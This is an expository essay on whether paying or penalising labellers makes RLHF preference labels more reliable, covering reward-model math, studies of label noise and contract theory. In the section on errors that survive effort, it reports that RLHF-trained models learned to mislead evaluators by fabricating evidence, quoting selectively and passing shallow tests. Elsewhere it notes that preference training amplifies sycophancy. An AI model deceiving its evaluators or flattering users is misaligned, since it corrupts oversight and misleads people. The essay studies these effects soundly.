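# Incentive-compatible human feedback: does staking real money make preference labels more reliable?

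## Preference labels, careless labelling and the kinds of stake

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of which outputs are better. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks one. That choice is a preference label, and the person is a labeller, who may be a volunteer, an ordinary user, a crowd worker or a contractor. Developers collect many labels and use them to train a language model to give the kind of answer people picked.

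Most labellers lose little or nothing when they give a careless or false label. Economists call a payment rule incentive-compatible when careful, truthful reporting is the labeller's best choice under stated assumptions. Researchers and companies have begun to design such rules for preference labels and similar work. Whether the rules help depends on how careless labels affect training, what the labeller stands to gain or lose, and what "reliable" means.

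### From a choice to a score

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three interfaces for collecting preferences. In an early one built by the AI company Anthropic, a labeller chats with a model and chooses between two possible replies. OpenAI's ChatGPT occasionally shows ordinary users two answers and asks them to choose one, and the public comparison site Arena also lets users declare a tie. Some interfaces ask how strongly the labeller prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. The "chosen" answer is only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

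A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is a model, trained on preference labels, that gives any output a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeller picks A is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

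An even split means a gap of zero. If 80% of labellers pick A, the gap is ln 4, or 1.39; at 99% it is 4.60. Only gaps matter, since adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. Many pairs get a single label, so nobody observes the 80%, and it has to be estimated from large numbers of similar comparisons.

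A developer can then use the scores to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, or can generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same link between choices and score gaps, so faults in the labels affect it too.

### What careless labels do to the score

The simplest model of carelessness has one parameter. With probability θ the labeller actually judges the pair; otherwise the labeller flips a coin. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use this model for hired annotators, and Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use an equivalent formula for the users of a chatbot. If a share p of careful labellers would pick A, the share of all labels that favour A is

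$$\theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \theta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Suppose 80% of careful labellers prefer A and 30% of labels are coin flips. Then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 71% of labels favour A, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. A still scores higher, as it will for any θ above zero, but its margin over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 21, so a developer needs at least twice as many labels to be equally sure which answer is ahead. The score gap shrinks most in clear-cut cases. Even if every careful labeller prefers A, only 85% of labels will favour it, which limits the gap to 1.73, and the reward model loses much of the difference between "somewhat better" and "obviously better".

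Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this on real reward models by swapping a random share of the labels in a standard dataset of conversations. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and 33% for one with 2 billion. Because a coin flip gives the right label half the time, this is equivalent to choosing about a third and two thirds of all labels by coin flip. Developers usually watch accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, and this fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped. Reward models can therefore tolerate some random carelessness, but developers who watch only accuracy could easily miss it.

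The coin-flip model assumes that labellers are equally careless on every pair, which is probably false. People check what is easy to check, such as fluency, length and a confident tone, and skip what takes work. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this uneven attention can distort the ranking as well as weaken the signal. Suppose careful judges would rank three answers A, B, C, with equal gaps between them. Labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but B to C 88% of the time, because only the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority is right on every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit still puts B above A, because it gives each answer only one score and B's large win over C raises its score above A's.

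An even split between labellers is therefore ambiguous. The two answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few labellers made the effort to notice. Collecting more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. The second case includes dangerous answers that read well, which is where more effort from labellers would help most.

Errors that labellers share are even more harmful. In the 80% example, careless labellers might pick the longer answer instead of flipping a coin. If B is longer and 40% of labels are careless, A gets only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the labels and the score gap turns negative. If the careless labellers flipped coins, A would get 68%. Collecting more labels averages out the noise from coin flips, but when labellers share a bias, it makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

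Labellers can share errors without being lazy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how the condition labellers are in while they work can shift their judgement. People doing the same job under the same conditions may share these shifts. Its example is a small shift, from 50% to 53% on some class of prompts, which by the formula above creates a gap of 0.12 where there should be none. Training can amplify such a bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if answers endorsing a user's false belief score higher on average than corrections do, even light training against those scores makes the model agree with false beliefs more often. They trace the difference in scores back to bias in the labels. A bonus for effort may do nothing here, because a labeller can read both answers with great care and sincerely prefer the flattering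 one.

### What a labeller can gain or lose

A labeller can have a stake in the label or in the outcome, and the two are easy to confuse. A stake in the label means that money or other value depends on how somebody judges the label itself. If the value depends on what somebody does with the label, such as which answer the labeller receives or how the model later behaves, the labeller has a stake in the outcome. The arrangements below are ordered from no stake, to stakes in the label, to a stake in the outcome.

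1. Unpaid labelling. A user who clicks on one of two answers earns nothing for a good label and forfeits nothing for a bad one. As Cai and Li point out, users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but they have neither an incentive nor an obligation to be consistent.
2. Flat pay, a fixed sum for each task or hour. The labeller gains the fee whatever the quality of the work, and if the fee is per task, careless labellers earn more per hour because they finish sooner. Liu and colleagues expect annotators whom nobody monitors to slide into random labels that save effort, without any bad intention.
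3. A performance bonus, which is extra pay for labels that pass a quality test. The test may be a golden question (an item with a known answer, mixed in among ordinary ones), a comparison with an expert's label or a repeat of an earlier item. The labeller can gain the bonus or miss it, and keeps the base pay either way.
4. Peer-based pay, which depends on how a labeller's answers relate to those of other labellers. It suits work that nobody can check directly. In the scheme that Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose for comparisons, the labeller gains by matching one peer and loses by matching another, where the two peers have judged related pairs. The payment comes to plus two units, zero or minus two.
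5. A deposit. The labeller puts up money or something else of value in advance and loses it if the label fails. Sapien's *Proof of Quality* sets out such a system for AI training data: contributors lock up the project's own tokens before complex tasks, more senior contributors review the work, and the penalty runs up to 25% of the stake for repeated faults and up to all of it for fraud. Contributors whose work passes earn a reward.
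6. A stake in the outcome. When a labeller compares replies at every turn of a conversation, the conversation normally continues with the chosen reply, so a person with a real question has to live with the pick. No money need change hands.

A labeller has a stake in a label when their gain or loss depends on it, and a wage alone does not create that dependence. A contractor on a good hourly rate whose labels nobody inspects has no more stake in any one of them than a volunteer does, and raising the rate does not change that. A higher rate may attract better people or make them feel they owe more care, but those are different mechanisms and need their own evidence. A contractor on flat pay who can lose the job over poor labels does have a stake in them, though a pay slip may not show it.

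The two stakes can also have opposite effects on honesty. Someone who needs a correct answer to a tax question has a reason to read both replies closely and pick honestly. Someone who wants a future model to praise a product also has a stake in the outcome, but it gives them a reason to lie. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between their own model, in which annotators mislabel to save effort, and Hao and Duan's, in which annotators misreport to sway the result. A strategic labeller misreports for money or influence, and giving them more to gain from the outcome makes the problem worse.

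### What "reliable" can mean

A "reliable" label might mean one that is careful, in that the labeller read both answers and thought about them (θ in the coin-flip model); consistent, in that the same person would give it again; honest, in that it reports what the labeller concluded; or representative, in that it reflects the views of the people whose preferences are supposed to count. A label can easily have some of these properties without the others. Someone who always picks the longer answer is consistent but not careful, and a strategic labeller may be careful and consistent but not honest. A pool of labellers can be careful, consistent and honest but still unrepresentative.

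The usual checks also measure different properties. Suppose again that 80% of careful people prefer A, and compare a labeller with an expert drawn from the same population. Two fully careful people will agree on 68% of such pairs. If the labeller flips a coin 30% of the time, agreement falls only to 63%, so honest differences of opinion hide most of the carelessness. Repeating items to the same labeller separates the cases better. Under the model of Liu and colleagues, a careful person with stable preferences gives the same answer twice every time, while the 30% coin-flipper does so 85% of the time. The model assumes that preferences are stable, or nearly so. A study by Wu gives some reason to doubt this. In it, 50 online workers compared AI answers and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the page secretly displayed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They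 failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. Even an honest label is less useful if the labeller had no firm preference.

The property a developer should pay for depends on what the label is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. As extensions of the designers, they answer as the designers would. As sources of evidence, they help establish a fact (is this dosage correct?) or the views of a community (would people find this offensive?). As authorities, they serve as a representative sample of the public and decide how the system ought to behave, such as whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. In this last role, their judgement counts because of who they are, not because it tracks some standard.

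Existing projects differ on this. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, to their own preferences, and they tended to screen out labellers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That is a sensible test when the aim is extension. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne interprets this as treating the workers as a source of evidence.

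The same reasoning applies when money depends on the test. Designer-written golden questions and agreement between labellers are reasonable measures of quality when the question has a common answer, as in extension and evidence about facts. Coyne advises against both measures where labellers report a population's preferences or exercise authority, because their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to record. A bonus for matching the majority would pay people in the minority to misreport, and a deposit forfeited for disagreeing would fine them for answering honestly. Repeating an item avoids this problem because it compares labellers only with themselves, but a labeller who follows a fixed shortcut will always pass.

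## Audits of preference data: how much disagreement is carelessness

A stake in the label can only repair errors that more effort or more honesty would repair. When two labellers disagree about a pair, there are several possible reasons, and they respond to money differently:

- One of them did not read the answers properly. This is the error a stake targets.
- They have different tastes. One likes detail and the other likes brevity, so both labels are accurate and there is nothing to fix.
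- One or both had no settled view and made up a preference on the spot. More thought might settle it, or might only produce another improvised answer.
- One lacks the knowledge to judge. Effort helps only if the labeller can look things up or work them out in the time available.

A shared bias, such as a liking for long or confident answers, makes labellers agree, so nobody will find it by counting disagreements.

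### Disagreement between labellers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. Labellers preferred different answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which all of them were indifferent or nearly so. The researchers read a sample of the contested pairs and noted likely causes, often several per pair. They cited answer length in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the answers in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than labellers' errors.

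That conclusion is plausible, but the method could not have found much carelessness, because the researchers classified the answers without observing the labellers and had no category for "did not read". If one answer has 356 words and the other 53, a disagreement caused by random choice looks like a disagreement about length. The disagreement rate doesn't rule out carelessness either. If careful labellers always agreed and 23% of labels were chosen at random, about 39% of pairs with four labels would contain at least one dissenter, the same rate as in MultiPref.

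Comparing tasks is more informative, and people evidently can agree when the question has a definite answer. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared pairs using four set criteria. All three gave the same label on 70 of 100 items, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.67 and 0.77. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

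People who disagree with each other may still be consistent in their own ratings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. They agreed fairly well about similarity of form but poorly about similarity of meaning. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, their ratings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. The study measured similarity rather than preference, but this pattern suggests that the raters were paying attention and interpreted the question differently from one another.

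### Asking the same person twice

Repeat tests of actual preferences give less reassuring results. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people earning $14 an hour compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight.

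If all of this instability came from people answering at random, and they could do so on either occasion, 40% of labels would be random, since 0.6² + (1 − 0.6²)/2 = 0.68. With so few comparisons, sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 25% to 60%. The estimate is also close to the most that random carelessness could explain, because people who find two answers nearly equal will switch between them however hard they try. The study's quality checks removed 151 of 972 judgements, or 16%, for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

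*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability within one sitting. Its 530 participants talked to four models at once, then ranked them and scored each from 0 to 100. A participant's top-ranked model also got their highest score in only 68.8% of trials. The same people were much steadier about what they wanted from AI in general. When shown a description of ideal AI behaviour that they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Someone with stable values can evidently still lack a firm view of which of several decent answers is best.

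### Whom a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels record no real preference. They reanalysed two datasets. In the first, PRISM, 1,500 people scored chatbot answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a deliberate focus on controversial and value-laden prompts, and Kirk and colleagues later re-recruited their participants from this group. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people $15 an hour to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. These ratings are similar to preference labels but not the same, since people rated requests, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline cases.

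In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs among 683, but only 44 had the same prompt, answer and model. They attributed 25 of the 44 to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no view to report, and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. Four looked like confusion or failure to read, and one like a real but unsettled view. One person in the non-attitude group scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. That person may have had no real view about a greeting, but the scores could also have come from moving the slider without reading. Since behaviour alone cannot separate the two explanations, carelessness could account for as few as 4 of the 44 cases or, if it explains all the non-attitudes too, as many as 29. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so their sample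 cannot be used to estimate how common either problem is.

The paper's headline figures come from PluriHarms and use a different measure. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. Raters below the median ratio, the "consistent" half, gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the rest. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, although the abstract presents the full 13.19 points as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters.

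The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) changed when they drew only from the consistent half of raters, which is filtering in the ordinary sense, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two, 28 of 150. Some borderline verdicts would flip with any random half of the raters, and the simulation did not include random halves for comparison.

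The filter probably does not isolate either careless raters or raters with unsettled views, because the prompts in PluriHarms range from harmless to plainly dangerous, often within the same theme. A careful rater who gives 10 to a question about how locks work and 90 to a request for burglary instructions gets a high ratio, and so does somebody clicking at random. Somebody who gives 85 to everything connected with crime looks consistent, which may partly explain why "consistent" raters were stricter.

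The paper's test with reworded requests is better evidence. Two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives each got an average harm rating of 6.2, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. If careless raters place the slider at random, only about 4% of ratings were careless. Two differently worded requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems got averages of 79.6 and 64.7, and 24% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The raters and the pay were the same, so random clicking cannot explain the difference, but skimming might. The median session covered 150 ratings and 60 survey questions in 65 minutes, or about 18 seconds per item, and a hurried reader may react to an alarming phrase. A stake could reduce errors of that kind, though three pairs of requests are too few to show how common they are.

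### Where noise rates above 20% come from

Research on training with imperfect labels often stress-tests methods by adding errors to 20% to 40% of the labels, and readers can easily mistake these rates for measured error rates. *ROPO* (2024) altered 20% or 40% of the labels at random, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses random flips at 20%, 30% and 40%. These errors come on top of any the labels already contained. The rates are also harsher than they sound, since swapping 20% of the labels does as much damage as replacing 40% with coin flips, which would leave about half of those labels unchanged.

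*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) comes closer to estimating the noise already present. It flipped labels in four datasets and measured how fast reward models lost confidence in their predictions. Confidence fell faster for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, than for some of the others, and the paper treats this as a possible sign that HH-RLHF had more noise at the start. But HH-RLHF also contains many more pairs of similar answers, and careful labellers would disagree on those too. The measured figures above 20%, such as the 32% of choices that changed after a three-day gap, are rates of disagreement, and converting them into error rates requires assuming what careful people would have said.

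### Errors that survive effort

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators a financial reason to be careful. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, and 10 science and engineering students to judge its programs. Readers earned $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each wrong one. For the programs, a correct verdict given with full confidence paid $9 and a wrong one $1. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

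After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 30% to 48%. For the passages, the researchers trained one model using a reward model built from earlier judgements of the same task, and evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%. They were choosing between two answers, so random guessing would have given an error rate of 50%.

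Laziness does not explain the rise. Readers used their full three minutes on answers from before and after RLHF, while the students spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The model had learned to quote selectively, invent convincing evidence and write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

The study does not measure the bonus's effect, because every evaluator was eligible for it. The time limits also matter, since a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, is too long to read properly in three minutes, even with a bonus. A stake might help more if labellers could choose how long to spend.

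Ordinary conversation may have no correct answer that would expose a shared bias. Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in a model's first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. Participants also scored more sycophantic conversations higher, even after adjusting for length, and the models trained on people's preferences were more sycophantic than the others. These choices may partly reflect a shortcut that a more careful labeller would avoid, and partly a sincere preference that a bonus for care would not change.

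### Changing labels without changing pay

Some disagreement arises because the question can be read in more than one way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, loses a point per move, and gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People compared two short stretches of driving and could judge them by the points collected so far or by how close the driving came to the best possible play. These criteria can conflict, for example when a vehicle picks up a coin but heads away from the goal.

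The researchers randomly assigned people to groups that differed only in their training, what the screen displayed or how the question was worded. Teaching people one criterion clearly moved their labels towards it, with ten people per group labelling 50 pairs each. Displaying the relevant score beside each stretch had a similar effect. Rewording the question worked less reliably, and training in the harder criterion did not carry over to a second game, perhaps because it tired people out.

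This was a game with a known scoring rule, so the size of the effects may not transfer to chatbot answers, but the lesson about stakes probably does. If one labeller takes "better" to mean more informative and another takes it to mean more reassuring, a bonus encourages each to apply their own definition more carefully. The obvious remedy for this kind of disagreement is clearer instructions.

### How much a stake could reach

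These studies suggest three reference points for random carelessness. The Goldman Sachs questions imply that about 5% of ratings were careless. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed about 15% of judgements through quality checks, and if carelessness caused every changed answer in its repeat test, the rate would be 40%. How much disagreement this causes depends on how often careful labellers would agree. The table uses the coin-flip model to show what share of the disagreements between two labellers would disappear if neither answered at random.

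| Labels that are coin flips | Careful people split 60:40 | Split 80:20 | Split 95:5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 1% | 5% | 29% |
| 15% | 1% | 14% | 54% |
| 40% | 3% | 26% | 73% |

Even a stake that eliminated carelessness would remove little of the disagreement on questions of taste or contested values. It might remove half on questions where careful people nearly all agree, such as whether an answer contains an obvious mistake. For paid and screened labellers, a careless share of 5% to 15% of labels seems most reasonable. If careful labellers split 80:20 on a question, the stake could then remove roughly a twentieth to a seventh of the disagreement.

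These figures are rough. None of the studies varied the stake, so the figures show at most how much carelessness a stake could remove. Unpaid users may be considerably more careless than screened workers. The table also leaves out shortcuts that labellers share, which could be the larger problem. High agreement doesn't prove that labellers were careful. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two AI judges comparing research ideas agreed exactly 82% of the time and human judges 44%, so labellers who secretly pass their work to a chatbot could look unusually reliable.

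Better estimates would need repeated items and a record of who gave each label, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that RLHF datasets do not reliably include labeller identities. Repeating items would add little to the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would add $250.

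## Theory: bonuses and penalties tied to checked labels

If 5% to 15% of the labels from screened workers are random, a company that wants fewer random labels has to decide how to judge a label and how much pay should depend on the result. Economists analyse such decisions with the principal-agent model, in which a principal (here the company) hires an agent (the labeller) but cannot see how hard the agent works. The principal therefore bases pay on something it can see that effort affects. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) lists online labour markets among the model's applications. In labelling, the company checks a sample of the labels and ties pay to the results.

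### The smallest bonus that works

A contract has to meet two conditions, and *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) gives the standard definitions. The incentive constraint requires that careful work leave labellers with more expected pay, after subtracting the cost of their effort, than careless work does, because they will choose whichever leaves them with more. The participation constraint requires that the job be worth at least as much to them as turning it down.

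Suppose that care costs a labeller $0.10 a label in extra effort, and that the company checks a random 10% of labels against an expert's answer. Careful labellers pass 80% of these checks, and careless ones, who flip coins, pass 50%. If each check passed earns a bonus b, care raises the expected bonus by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) × b, or 0.03b a label. That has to be at least $0.10, so the bonus must be at least $3.33. In general,

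$$b \ge \frac{\text{cost of care}}{\text{share of labels checked} \times (\text{careful pass rate} - \text{careless pass rate})}.$$

Now suppose the labeller could earn $0.30 elsewhere in the time one label takes. A careful labeller expects $0.27 a label in bonuses, so the company must add $0.13 in base pay to cover that $0.30 and the $0.10 cost of care. A careless labeller would average $0.30 a label, including base pay. The company pays only the minimum a careful labeller would accept, but about two thirds of that pay now depends on the checks.

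If the labeller's alternative is worth only $0.10, a total of $0.20 would be enough to keep a careful labeller, but the bonuses alone come to $0.27. The company would have to charge a fee of $0.07 a label to recover the difference, and often it can't. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, noted that crowdsourcing platforms let companies pay workers but not penalise them. Contract theorists call this restriction limited liability.

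Better checks lower the minimum bonus. If the company replaces the expert checks with golden questions that careful people pass 98% of the time, while coin-flippers still pass half, the minimum falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.48) = $2.08. Checking less often raises the minimum, so at a checking rate of 1%, the original $3.33 becomes $33.33. The average payment stays the same, so the company could check very rarely and offer very large bonuses if labellers cared only about average pay, but real labellers also care about risk.

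### Replacing the bonus with a deposit

Instead of paying $3.33 for each check passed, the company could ask for a deposit and keep $3.33 of it for each check failed. Care reduces the failure rate from 50% to 20%, which on average saves the labeller 0.1 × 0.3 × $3.33 = $0.10 a label, the same amount the labeller gained by taking care under the bonus. For a risk-neutral labeller, who cares only about average pay, a deposit can therefore replace a bonus of the same size.

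This equivalence covers only the incentive constraint. If the company switches to a deposit and leaves base pay at $0.13, a careful labeller averages $0.07 a label, which is less than the cost of care, and goes elsewhere. The company has to raise the base to $0.47 to restore the average of $0.40. A deposit saves it money only when limited liability was forcing it to overpay, as with the labeller who had a $0.10 alternative, and the labeller then earns less by the amount the company saves. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) describes the extreme version, in which the principal "sells" the whole project to the agent. The agent pays an upfront price equal to the project's expected revenue minus costs, then receives all the revenue. The agent then puts in the ideal effort but makes no net gain on average.

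Careful labellers can also lose money through bad luck, which the averages don't show. In a batch of 100 labels with 10 checks, a careful labeller has an 89% chance of losing at least $3.33 and a 12% chance of losing $13.33 or more, out of base pay of $46.67. Golden questions reduce the chance of any loss to 18%. A bonus contract with the same average pay involves the same luck, but an unlucky labeller only misses out on extra money and never has to hand any over. Under the deposit contract, the labeller must put up $33.33 to cover the worst case before starting a batch that pays $40 on average. Some careful people don't have the cash, and others won't risk it on a stranger's judgement of their work.

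Requiring a deposit put many people off in a large trial with smokers. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* compared rewards of $800 for quitting with rewards of $650 plus the return of a $150 deposit. ACP Internist's *Loss aversion most effective incentive for smoking cessation* (2015) reports that 90% of smokers offered the reward programmes accepted, against only 13.9% of those offered the deposit programmes. Of those who accepted, 52.3% in the deposit groups stayed smoke-free for six months, against 17.1% in the reward groups. Much of that gap came from differences in who signed up. Among people who would have accepted either offer, the deposit raised the success rate by an estimated 13.2 percentage points. The rewards produced more quitters overall because so few people accepted the deposit.

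Both findings probably matter for labelling, though quitting smoking is very different from comparing chatbot answers. A deposit may motivate people more than a bonus of the same size, contrary to the risk-neutral model. Requiring a deposit may also leave a company with labellers who are unusually confident or well-off, which is a serious problem if their preferences are supposed to represent the public's.

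### Expert checks and repeated items

The 80% pass rate in the example depends on the question as well as on the labeller. In the model that Liu and colleagues use in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a labeller who takes care over a share θ of labels agrees with the expert with probability

$$\frac{1 + c\,\theta}{2}, \qquad \text{where } c \text{ is the average of } 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

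Here $p$ is the probability that a careful labeller picks answer A, and $p_e$ is the probability that the expert does. If $p_e = p$, an 80% pass rate means that careful labellers split about 89 to 11. On pairs where they split more evenly, care makes less difference to the pass rate, so the bonus has to be larger.

Closer pairs also make careless labellers hard to identify. Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks an inspector who knew the true split of opinion on every pair would need. For three of their four datasets, the inspector needed 100 to 500 checks per labeller to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth, in which most pairs had a clear winner, needed far fewer. A labeller might produce 1,000 labels a week, so the company would have to check a few hundred of those, and experts with that much time could label the data themselves.

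Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring instead, which needs no expert. Some pairs are shown twice, and the monitor counts how often a labeller's two answers match. To allow for honest changes of mind, the model assumes that a careful labeller repeats a choice 99% of the time in the main calculations and 90% in the least favourable variation. Under these assumptions, repeated pairs outperform expert checks by the widest margin on a safety dataset where most pairs were close.

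The assumptions look optimistic, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If most of the other 32% were honest changes of mind, repeating an item tests care no better than comparing a label with an expert's opinion on a moderately contested pair. Fixed shortcuts are a worse problem because they produce the same answer each time and so pass every repeat. The table applies the bonus formula to these cases, still assuming that care costs $0.10 and the company checks 10% of labels.

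| Type of check | Careful labeller passes | Careless labeller passes | Minimum bonus per check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label, careful people split 60:40 | 52% | 50% | $50.00 |
| Expert's label, split 80:20 | 68% | 50% | $5.56 |
| Expert's label, split 89:11 | 80% | 50% | $3.33 |
| Golden question | 98% | 50% | $2.08 |
| Repeated item, stable preferences | 99% | 50% | $2.04 |
| Repeated item, preferences as unstable as in the three-day test | 68% | 50% | $5.56 |
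| Repeated item, careless labeller always picks the longer answer | 99% | 100% | no bonus works |

In the last case a bonus does harm, because it gives careful labellers a reason to adopt a fixed rule too. Repeats are probably safer for measuring carelessness than for setting pay.

### Paying per check or setting a pass mark

A contract that pays a fixed sum for each check passed is linear, because pay rises in a straight line with the share of checks passed. A binary contract, which a company might find simpler, pays one bonus to everyone who reaches a pass mark. Liu and colleagues compare the two by their shortfall, which is how much less the company gains when it relies on n checks than in the ideal case where it can see effort directly.

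If labellers are risk-neutral, even a single check can be enough to avoid any shortfall. Risk-averse labellers want extra pay to accept uncertain pay, which creates a shortfall roughly proportional to the variance of their pay. Under a linear contract, pay depends on the average of n independent checks, so its variance and the shortfall both shrink as 1/n. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on that rate.

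A pass mark should do much better if the labeller's care stays comfortably above the required standard. The chance of failing through bad luck then falls exponentially as checks are added, and pay soon becomes almost certain. But the labeller can see this safety margin too, and has an incentive to use it up by taking less care.

A company might check 100 labels in a batch of 1,000 and pay a $110 bonus if at least 65 pass. Taking care over every label costs the labeller $100 in effort, and a labeller who does so misses the bonus about once in 7,000 batches. The labeller does better by taking care over only about 70% of the labels, which saves about $30 of effort and raises the chance of missing the bonus to about 7%, an expected loss of about $8. Raising the pass mark to 75 makes full care worthwhile again, but a labeller who is always careful then loses the whole bonus in 9% of batches.

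The general argument runs along the same lines. Let d be the distance between the labeller's chosen level of care and the level that would only just meet the mark, B the bonus and k the cost of a little more care. In the simplest case, where check scores follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the labeller keeps adding care until its marginal reward falls to its marginal cost:

$$B\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\; e^{-n d^2/2} = k.$$

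The left-hand side is a bell curve centred on the mark, and it becomes taller and narrower as n grows. The solution is a margin d of about $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, which shrinks towards zero as checks accumulate. The chance of missing the mark from that position is approximately

$$\frac{k}{B\sqrt{n \log n}},$$

and the variance of pay, and with it the shortfall, shrinks at the same slow rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 reduces the shortfall to 25% of its former size under a linear contract but only to 44% under a binary one. Earlier research did find an exponential rate for pass marks, but it allowed the agent only a few fixed levels of effort. A labeller who must choose between full care and half care cannot ease off slightly. Real labellers can.

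The linear contract has a faster rate, but in the example it costs the company more. Bonuses of $3.33 a check would cost $267 a batch on average, because even a coin-flipper collects half of them. The $110 bonus with a pass mark of 75 is enough because coin-flippers almost never reach that mark. However, the pass mark makes a careful labeller's pay riskier, with a standard deviation of $31 compared with $13 under the linear contract.

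The quality of the checks matters as much as the form of the contract. Both shortfalls depend on n times the information in each check, which is $c^2/(1 - c^2\theta^2)$ in this model. For a labeller who is always careful, a golden question with a 98% pass rate carries about 21 times as much information as an expert check with an 80% pass rate. For a labeller who is careful 95% of the time, the ratio is about ten.

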